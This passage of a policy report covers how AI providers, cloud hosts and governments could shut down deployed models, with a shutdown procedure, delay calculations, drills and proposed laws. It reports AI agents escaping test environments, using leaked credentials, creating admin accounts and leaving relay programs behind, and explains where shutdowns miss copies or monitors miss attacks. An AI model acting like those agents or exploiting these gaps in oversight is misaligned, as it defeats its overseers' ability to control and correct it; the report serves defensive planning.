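| Networks | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Cloud hosts, internet service providers and the owner of each network |
| API access | Revoke one customer's key | Refuse every request for the model | The provider on its own API; elsewhere, whoever operates the gateway |
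| Agent software | End one session | Block every agent built on a particular program | Whoever runs the agent, often an API customer |

The right level depends on where the harm comes from. If a criminal is using the ordinary commercial service, blocking an address or restricting API access may be enough. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing, companies that have never worked together may need to act at several levels at once.

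Disconnecting a data centre stops everyone else's work there and may not stop the model. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, points out that an application spread across cloud regions and outside services may continue to run elsewhere.

Refusing requests at the gateway is usually faster, but there are several gateways. AWS alone had to stop Claude Fable 5 on two services, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026).

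Agents need their own shutdown switch because they can hold passwords and act in other companies' systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade the shutdown. That can only be true of credentials the product controls. In the Hugging Face incident, agents found other people's credentials on the public internet and used those. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

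All these switches depend on an order reaching the right machine. With a keep-alive signal, the machine instead stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require such a message every minute. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had earlier proposed chips with an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among possible data-centre controls, alongside limits on the connections between chips.

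If the chips need a new signal every minute, a brief fault in the signalling service could cut off every hospital and insurer using them. A monthly licence would keep them running through the fault but could also leave a dangerous model running for a month. CNAS also thinks that existing versions need hardening against tampering and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate, so providers cannot rely on this method yet.

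A provider can already build a weaker version into its own software. Each server could check every five minutes whether the model is still approved, and stop running it if no answer comes for half an hour. This would also stop a copy that staff had forgotten to list.

### A shutdown procedure

The procedure below is an example for a provider that sells a model through its own API and several cloud hosts.

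| Step | What staff do | How they know it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm authority | Check who gave the order and record the time | Every host has authenticated the order |
| Stop new requests | Refuse requests for the model at every gateway | Test requests fail on every route |
| Revoke keys | Cancel the credentials of the model's agents and any that could restart the model | The old credentials fail when staff try them |
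| Stop inference | Shut the model down at each site and have each cloud host do the same | The model's chips are idle |
| End agents and scheduled jobs | Stop sessions, empty queues and remove programs that agents left behind | Nothing runs or waits to run |
| Preserve weights and logs | Suspend deletion, copy the logs and lock the weights in storage | Someone has opened the copies and checked them |
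| Move critical users | Send their requests to an agreed backup | The users confirm that it works |
| Verify | Have people outside the shutdown team search for remaining copies | The search finds nothing, including in billing records |
| Set conditions for restart | Write down what must be true first and who will decide | A named person has signed the conditions |

Staff shouldn't follow the rows strictly in sequence. They need to stop deleting logs before they switch anything off, and they need to start moving critical users as soon as they receive the shutdown order.

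An on-call responder who can declare a level 4 incident alone should also be able to stop the model alone for about an hour while more senior people join the response. Not every company has made clear who can do this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies for the nonprofit, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Executives have reasons to delay a shutdown. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts their competitive position and disrupts their operations.

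Cloud hosts have to be sure that a shutdown order is genuine, because otherwise an attacker could take a major model offline with just a forged email. The provider and each host can prepare by exchanging the names of people on call and agreeing that any order will come as a signed message, which the host then confirms by calling a known number.

It is usually better to disable the model and revoke only the customer keys an attacker holds, since the same keys may give access to the backup model. Revoking the credentials that agents hold is more urgent, and a list of those the provider issued may not cover them all. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had created two administrator accounts for themselves on an internal service in late June. Cancelling their original credentials would have left both accounts open.

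Stopping the program that runs a model may not keep the model offline. The software that manages a data centre normally restarts programs that fail, so staff also have to set it to run zero copies. They should also check for versions that customers have adapted with their own data, because these can have the same dangerous ability under different names.

An agent normally sends the model a new request for each step, so closing the gateways stops the agent at its next request, which may be partway through a task. If the insurer's agent moves files by deleting the original and then saving a copy, a shutdown between the two steps loses a file. Customers can avoid this by having agents save the copy first and record each completed step.

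Some work can continue after the gateways close. A batch of 50,000 documents that a customer submitted overnight may already be in a queue behind the gateway. Programs that an agent started on other machines can keep running without the model. In May, some of OpenAI's agents put a small program on Hugging Face's servers to relay their internet traffic. The owner of the servers has to remove such a program, so the provider must tell them where it is.

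Deleting the weights would prevent a restart, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators need to find out what went wrong. The provider can instead encrypt the stored weights and require two people to unlock them. Cutting the power also destroys anything held only in a machine's memory. When OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it kept the service's storage intact.

The hardest conflict is between stopping the model quickly and keeping it available to critical users. Suppose these users account for 1% of a service that handles 2,000 requests a second, and moving them to a backup takes 15 minutes. Keeping the model open to them during the move means handling another 18,000 requests. That may be acceptable if the model sometimes gives wrong answers and the users know to check them, but not if an attacker may have got into one of their accounts.

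Whoever verifies the shutdown should look for copies beyond the original list. They can check which chips are busy and what the cloud hosts are still charging for, since a forgotten copy still uses electricity and costs money. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff missed one saved version and found it six days after the supposed shutdown. This was more serious than the usual delay in finding a stray server because the agents could break into systems.

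Staff should write the conditions for restart on the day of the shutdown, before lost revenue influences their judgement. Repairing the known weakness is not enough. After OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and OpenAI traced the escape to a separate flaw in the same software. Staff also need to clear old tasks before a restart, or thousands of agents may resume week-old work that no longer makes sense.

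### The cost of delay

Suppose a model handles 2,000 requests a second at three sites, which stop at different times after the order.

| Site | Share of traffic | Requests per second | Minutes until it stops | Requests answered after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1,400 | 2 | 168,000 |
| B | 25% | 500 | 10 | 300,000 |
| C | 5% | 100 | 45 | 270,000 |
| All sites | 100% | 2,000 | | 738,000 |

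Each figure in the last column is the site's requests per second multiplied by the seconds until it stops. Site C handles a twentieth of the traffic but answers over a third of the requests that get through. Halving the time at site A would cut the total by 84,000 requests, while stopping site C in ten minutes would cut it by 210,000. Site C might be a small region of a cloud host where the night engineer has to find out who is calling, so a better contact list could help more than faster software.

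The table assumes that traffic does not move between sites. Many services automatically send requests to another site when one stops responding. If site C can handle twice its normal load and reaches that limit as soon as site A closes, it will answer 528,000 requests, and the total will be nearly a million. Staff should therefore close all the gateways before they shut down any site.

The total number of requests matters most when each answer can do harm, as with the dangerous dose of heart medicine. It matters less when misuse is rare. At the earlier classifier example's rate of one forbidden request in a million, 738,000 requests would contain fewer than one on average. If an agent is trying to copy itself to other machines, the 45 minutes matter most, because a single agent at the smallest site may be enough.

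Deciding to shut a model down can let through more requests than carrying out the decision. At 120,000 requests a minute, a half-hour meeting would add 3.6 million, almost five times the number that get through during the shutdown.

Providers can save that time by automating the decision. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. It is working on systems that would end evaluations if staff did not respond quickly to an alert, and on tools to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company. These plans cover its internal tests, where a false alarm would waste some research time. An automatic switch on a public model could cut off millions of people by mistake, and an attacker might learn to trigger it.

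Automation is also useless if the monitor never raises an alert. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitor it used with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, by running it ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving an order from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm and ran a script that sent it the word "hi" about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:58. At 9:59 the API returned an error stating that Fable 5 was not available and recommending Opus 4.8.

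Willison's access therefore lasted four hours and 38 minutes after the order. At 2,000 requests a second, a model would answer about 33 million requests in that time. The log covers one account on one route, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Bedrock customers' access depended on a separate request from Anthropic to AWS. Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported that this request covered all regions.

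Much of the delay may have had non-technical causes, since Anthropic disagreed with the order and its staff had to work out how to comply with a rule about nationality. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. It is unclear when the 90 minutes began, so Willison's log does not prove that Anthropic missed the deadline.

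The conditions were also fairly easy. The order covered two models, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and nobody suggested that the two models were trying to stay online.

### Drills

Shutting down a popular model just to test the procedure would harm the people who rely on it. A provider can instead place a small, harmless model at every site and on every cloud host, with a few test agents and scheduled jobs, and shut it down using the full procedure. Staff on call shouldn't know the date in advance. At least one drill a year should start at night or on a holiday, when the best-informed engineer is unavailable.

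Shutting down a harmless test model cannot test everything, because the model carries little traffic and has no real customers. Providers also regularly retire old models on dates they announce months ahead, and most customers have moved to other models by the final day. Staff could test the emergency procedure by using it that day instead of winding the model down gradually, while a few volunteers still send it real work.

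The provider should record at least these measures:

- minutes from the alert to the order, and from the order to the last answer at each site
- requests answered after the order
- copies missing from the original list
- agents and scheduled jobs still active after an hour
- the share of critical users whose backup worked, and how long they waited for it
- minutes needed to restart the model safely

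Someone outside the team could test the verification step by hiding ten extra copies of the harmless model. If the searchers find only seven, their method needs improvement. Finding all ten is encouraging but only limited evidence that the method is reliable, because a method that misses a quarter of copies would still find all ten in about one drill in 18.

In a shutdown drill, some calls should go to people who can refuse the order, so that the provider learns what might block a real shutdown. A cloud host may refuse, for example, because the caller is not on its list of authorized contacts. The provider should fix any such problem and then repeat that part of the drill.

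### What providers have shown

There is no public evidence that any provider has tested a full shutdown of a deployed model across all its sites and cloud hosts. The closest evidence is about smaller measures.

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which parts of an emergency response they had in place. The options included a worldwide rollback within 12 hours, restrictions on particular abilities and a live drill, but not a full shutdown. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked every option. OpenAI cited its rollback of GPT-4o, and Anthropic referred to its policy documents. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

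A year earlier, Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) and xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that they had tested a rollback within 12 hours, but neither reported a live drill. Z.ai's later answer therefore suggests progress, though the company published no timings or results. The index gave Z.ai a D− overall but credited it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents.

Twelve hours is a generous limit for an emergency. A model that handles 2,000 requests a second would answer 86 million in that time. A rollback is also an easier test than a shutdown, because customers keep a working service and nobody has to find every agent or move critical users elsewhere.

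A provider may have run a full shutdown test and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid showing attackers where it is slow. It could still publish the date, the number of sites and the total time without naming the slowest site. Until it does, a buyer who needs the results has to ask for them under a confidentiality agreement.

### Copies the provider cannot reach

A provider that publishes a model's weights can stop its own service, remove the files from its website and ask other hosts to withdraw their copies. This makes new copies harder to get and may stop many large users, but anyone who already has the files can keep running the model. Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model, on a laptop, where a shutdown switch in a data centre would not affect it. The largest open models need specialised servers, so a cloud company could stop the copies on its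 own machines if it knew what its customers were running.

A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to shut the model down. It can wait to publish until it has learned more about the model's faults from months of supervised use, but it cannot undo publication if it later finds a worse fault.

Governments may run models on closed networks that the provider cannot enter. In a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that it has no visibility into its technology and no kill switch for it once the Pentagon has deployed it. According to a declaration quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

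Anthropic made this argument in its own defence because the Pentagon had called it a supply chain risk. A military customer may not want a provider to have an off switch, since the provider or an enemy could use it during an operation. If the provider has no switch, the customer needs its own, and the provider needs to supply a tested shutdown procedure and a way to send an urgent warning, though it cannot check whether the customer acts on a warning.

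If a model's weights are stolen, the provider may not know whom to warn. Vermeer told Hall that existing security tools could isolate a system as long as defenders know where it is running. If investigators trace a stolen copy to a commercial data centre, the centre's operator can disconnect the machines, though the thief may have other copies. Vermeer has also explored AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system, an idea Hall calls far more speculative.

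Shutting down the official service after a model is stolen might even help the thief if hospitals and banks were using the same model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Unless the thief also has access to the official service, the provider may do better to leave it running and help likely targets prepare.

### How customers can prepare

Fable 5 was unavailable from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, a gap of 12 working days. According to Nolan, a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Customers fared much better if they could easily switch models. Cloudmagazin (2026) pointed out that teams whose software did not depend on one model could move to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online.

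The claims assistant illustrates the value of a backup model. Suppose the insurer receives 1,200 claims a day and has 40 clerks, who each spend 450 minutes a day on them. A claim takes 10 minutes with the assistant, 14 with an older model as backup, and 25 without any AI.

| What the clerks have | Claims they can handle per day | Backlog after 12 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Normal assistant | 1,800 | None |
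| Assistant with older model | About 1,285 | None |
| No assistant | 720 | 5,760 |

Without a backup, the insurer would need almost ten working days to clear the backlog after the assistant returned. The older model is 40% slower but prevents the backlog, so a backup doesn't have to be as good as the model it replaces.

The software company behind the assistant can prepare by sending all its calls to the model through one part of its program, so that staff can change the model there. It should keep instructions that work with the backup model, and run a sample of real claims through both models each month. Its program also needs to recognise a shutdown. The error Willison received had the code 404, which means "not found", and a program that only retried would have kept failing.

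The choice of backup depends on which failure the customer wants to guard against. An older model from the same provider is the easiest to switch to, and it was enough in June, but it would not help if the whole provider went offline. A second provider covers that case, unless both run on the same cloud host and that host fails. Many customers may also switch to the same backup at once. A service running at 70% of capacity can take only about 43% more traffic before it has to reject requests, so a customer with critical work should reserve capacity in advance.

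The insurance firm does not control any of this, but it can ask the software company which model the assistant uses, what replaces it and when someone last tested the replacement. It should ask its other suppliers too, because several products with different names may rely on the same model. The research firm Gartner advises companies to design processes that do not collapse if a vendor has to go offline. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies are also asking AI vendors for something like a kill switch of their own.

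Employees need preparation as much as software does. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its classified networks, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that swapping the model would take minutes but retraining its users would take much longer. The insurer could have its clerks process claims by hand for one afternoon every few months to find out whether they still remember how, and which claims could safely wait until the assistant came back.

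## Government power to order a shutdown

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because the US government had told it to restrict them. Laws and bills about such shutdowns address whether a provider must be able to stop its model and, separately, whether a government may order it to. A law that requires only the ability to stop a model leaves the provider to decide when to use it. Without that requirement, officials with the power to order a shutdown may discover during an emergency that the provider cannot reach every copy.

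Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. In Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Moran talks about humans keeping the ability to control what they build, while Lieu also wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models.

### The power the government used in June

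The Commerce Department issued the June order under export control law, which limits the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Such controls had often focused on chips, computing hardware and access to computing power. The government had never used them to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

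The government's legal authority for the order is doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order targeted the mere use of a model, while the underlying laws govern transfers of technology. A foreigner who asks Fable 5 to summarise a file receives a summary, not the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so outsiders had little information about it.

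Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, so no court ruled on them. Other providers would probably do the same, because a lawsuit could easily take longer than satisfying the officials, and the company would need their goodwill afterwards. The government therefore still has this power, and its limits are unknown.

In practice the order cut off everyone, not just foreigners. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the 18-day outage on the government's lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted, standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks. Without these, the government resorts to emergency export controls and private pressure. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, concluded that the order hurt cybersecurity defenders and angered Europeans.

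### Who H.R. 9917 would cover

H.R. 9917 would require a switch and let the government order its use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure.

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

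- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

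Cloud hosts, as well as developers, can meet these conditions. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock and sells access to it, so AWS could have its own duty to be able to stop the model if it earns enough from those sales. That would be useful because Anthropic cannot stop the copies on Bedrock itself. The software company behind the claims assistant would almost certainly earn too little to qualify.

The revenue condition leaves a gap because it is based on the previous year's revenue. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model launched in June has none, and its provider would not have to be able to shut it down until January at the earliest. Treating successive models as one technology would avoid the problem, but the bill leaves unclear whether they count as one. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a new company whose first model turned out to be dangerous.

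The Secretary could close this gap by updating the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology", which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Each update must weigh the burden on small businesses against the need to cover companies that could advance AI abilities relevant to national security.

### What covered companies would have to be able to do

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered entity to maintain the ability to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. The rule would also require each entity to report covered incidents to the Secretary.

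The bill also lists graded measures, from slowing the model to shutting it down, much like O'Brien and colleagues' deployment corrections. They include moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must consider whether to require a framework of such measures and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary does not have to adopt the framework, so a rule that required only the four basic abilities would comply with the bill.

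CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a model would be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule. Companies might therefore have to build their shutdown switches before the government publishes its advice on how to build them.

DW, the German broadcaster, objected that a kill switch for public products would not stop a model still in testing, such as the version of GPT-5.6 Sol involved in the Hugging Face incident. That is true of a law limited to released products, but H.R. 9917 may also cover unreleased models. Its duty to have a kill switch applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model once a company qualifies through its commercial ones. The bill's exclusion for structured testing is part of the definition of a covered incident, so it limits the government's power to issue orders but not the duty to have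 a switch.

### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could require any of the four basic actions.

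Officials could use this power only after a covered incident had occurred. They would not always have to wait for harm, since some covered incidents involve none. But if someone stole a model's weights, officials might have strong evidence that an attack was coming and still be unable to order anything until the model did something that counted as a covered incident. The graded framework uses a more practical test, "credible risk", which the drafters did not apply to the emergency order.

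As soon as practicable, a company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical records a running system sends back), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had obeyed. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An order would bind only the company that received it, so to stop Claude everywhere, the Secretary might need to issue separate orders to Anthropic and to each cloud host that runs its own copy.

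If the Secretary ordered a shutdown at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the company could challenge the order, but the challenge would not suspend it.

| Deadline | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
| Noon, Wednesday 3 March | The company petitions the Secretary to reconsider |
| Monday 8 March | The Secretary answers, if the company petitioned at the last moment; silence counts as a refusal |
| Friday 30 April | The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order |

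The model would stay off throughout unless the Secretary relented or the court intervened. The company could go to court without waiting for the Secretary's answer, and would probably do so at once if it was quickly losing customers.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. A company that repaired the fault on the tenth day would have missed the 48-hour window and would have to persuade the Secretary informally or hope that the court acted quickly. A simple improvement would be for each order to lapse after a week unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence, which would give officials a reason to check whether the danger had passed.

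A company that broke the bill's ordinary rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would consider its culpability, good faith and willingness to report its own violation. Trivial or technical violations that the company corrected within 30 days of discovering them would not count.

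The maximum penalty of $20 million a day may be small for the largest providers, since a model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year could cover it from daily sales. The bill also lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for relief. A court order would probably deter such a company more than the fine, because executives who defied it would risk being held in contempt.

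### Where the bills in Congress stand

The U.S. House of Representatives received H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that favour safeguards on powerful AI, support the bill, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass it by the end of the year. It had not become law by 5 December. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

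In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his own proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. The Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Unanimous consent is a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, so the result does not show how a majority would vote.

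Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model before release does less damage than shutting it down later, because no hospital or insurer depends on it yet, but officials would have only test results to judge it by. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could undo much of what California is planning.

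### California from SB 1047 to the November report

California's legislature tried to require a shutdown capability two years before H.R. 9917. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), included stopping the training of the model, the model itself and all derivatives, but only those under the developer's control.

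Two parts of SB 1047 went further than H.R. 9917 does. The bill required developers to describe in detail, in a safety protocol, the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and to publish a copy with only limited redactions. Customers could then have learned in advance what might cut off their service. The bill also covered operators of large computing clusters. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down any resources that customer was using to train or run a model. This would have allowed a shutdown at the data centre even if the developer refused to act.

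SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The Attorney General could sue a developer that violated the law and ask a judge for an injunction. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the penalty for a first violation could reach $20 million, the same as the penalty for one day of disobedience under H.R. 9917.

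Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. H.R. 9917 has the same weakness, since its threshold is also $100 million of computing power. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, contains no shutdown duty.

The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 brought the idea back. On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang (2026) makes the comparison in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed a state agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether changes to the law would be feasible and effective. One possible change was a compulsory kill switch for frontier models, which outside verifiers would test continually. The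 order itself did not require any company to build a kill switch, although some headlines suggested it did.

That part of the order asked about requiring a switch. Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The report also recommends that the state itself have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to prepare containment protocols for shutting down their models and have someone verify them.

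The state's trigger may be narrower than the one in H.R. 9917. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that the state could use its power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. This would give the people who know the model best the first chance to act and spare a company already dealing with the problem. It could also delay a shutdown. OpenAI's staff missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but never refused to act, so a state that needed a refusal could have waited for weeks.

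None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A statute would have to specify which official could order a shutdown, what evidence they would need and how a company could appeal.

### The European Commission's power

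The EU's AI Act already lets officials take a general-purpose model off the market. Article 93 empowers the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk or to bring the provider into compliance. Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, a provider that fails to comply faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

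Providers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the enforcement powers took effect. The information requests the Commission sent in October were a much milder step.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act works more like a product-safety power than an emergency shutdown power. Before requesting a withdrawal, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding instead. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but it can skip this in urgent cases. A model answering 2,000 requests a second would answer about 1.7 billion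 in ten days, so the power would be of little use against a dangerous fault unless the Commission treated the fault as urgent.

The Commission's power is also limited to the European market. Anthropic could comply with a withdrawal by refusing connections from the EU while the model kept running in Virginia. That would protect Europeans from bad medical advice but not from an agent that attacked their computers from abroad. The Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to halt it, but it has no similar rule for general-purpose models as such, so the Commission could demand a recall that the provider had never prepared for.

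| Measure | Must the provider be able to stop its model? | Who could order a stop? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | No | Commerce Department, by restricting foreign access | Law, though the use in June is legally untested |
| H.R. 9917 | Yes | Secretary of Homeland Security | Bill in the House |
| SB 1047 | Yes | A judge, if the Attorney General sued | Vetoed in 2024 |
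| California's November report | Yes | State officials, in an emergency | Recommendation |
| Article 93 of the AI Act | No specific duty | European Commission, for the EU market | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |

### Objections to a government switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the person who decides, so the dispute on that point is whether it names the right person. The criticisms about what would be shut off and when largely hold.

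Because the loss-of-control category has no minimum severity, even trivial misbehaviour could in principle justify an emergency order. The proportionality requirement should rule out a shutdown then, but a company would have to obey the order before arguing that it was disproportionate. The Secretary could not correct this in the yearly rule, because the bill requires updates to the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" but does not mention "covered incident". Congress could fix the problem by adding a threshold of harm or risk to the loss-of-control category.

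It is equally unclear how much an order would shut off. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, interprets it as covering AI agents as well as the models behind them. This fits the bill's definition of an AI system, which includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. If a fault in Fable's safeguards made it dangerous, the Secretary might order Anthropic to shut down "the technology", and hospitals with verified access to Mythos could lose it unnecessarily. An order should list the models, versions and platforms it applies to.

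A cabinet secretary can act within hours and has access to secret intelligence that a judge or state agency may lack. But the Secretary is a politician whom the president can dismiss. SB 1047 left the decision to a court, which is more independent but usually slower. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, but such a lawsuit is far too slow to stop an attack in progress. A law could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary order a shutdown for, say, 72 hours and requiring a judge's approval to extend it. Judges already decide urgent applications within days, and a company would know that an unjustified order could last only a limited time.

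A less prominent part of H.R. 9917 shows the risk of political abuse most clearly. A covered company must be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service, and an emergency order may require it to do so. Usage policies are long and forbid many legal activities. After a genuine incident, a Secretary could try to cut off a hostile newspaper or a campaign group for supposedly breaching a private contract. The order would still have to be proportionate to the incident, and a court might well overturn it. Deleting the reference to terms of service would remove the temptation, and providers can already enforce their own terms.

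Lieu's argument for a clear process is strongest here. In June the government acted through an unpublished letter under a law written for other purposes. H.R. 9917 would require a formal determination and a report to Congress, and would provide a right to go to court, all of which would make abuse harder to hide. However, the bill does not make its procedure the only one. An administration that found it inconvenient could return to its export control powers, which would be as broad as before. To get the full benefit of a clear process, Congress would have to limit the other ways to reach the same result.

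Some opponents think the switch itself is the greater danger, as the title of Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) indicates. Wrongly shutting down a model that helps run hospitals or defend power companies could do more damage than the fault the order was meant to stop. The damage depends heavily on whether customers have a backup, which the bill addresses only at the rulemaking stage. When issuing an order, the Secretary would not have to consider critical infrastructure explicitly, except as part of proportionality. SB 1047 was better on this point because it required the developer to consider the risk of such disruption during the shutdown. Yet the danger of misuse is a reason to control the switch carefully, not to leave providers unable to stop their models. Providers can already do so, at least on their own services, and some have.

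A last objection is that the bill would burden companies that keep control of their models and do nothing about those that publish the weights. Lieu replied, in an interview reported in Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies without authorisation. That is a good reason to start with closed models while they remain the most capable, but if an open model catches up, a shutdown order will not reach it. Under the bill, however, the Secretary is to consider how companies make their weights available when updating its definitions, and a large host that sells access to an open model could already be a covered entity.

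### A switch the Pentagon does not want

While members of Congress were proposing to require kill switches, the Pentagon was arguing in court that a provider's control over its model was dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

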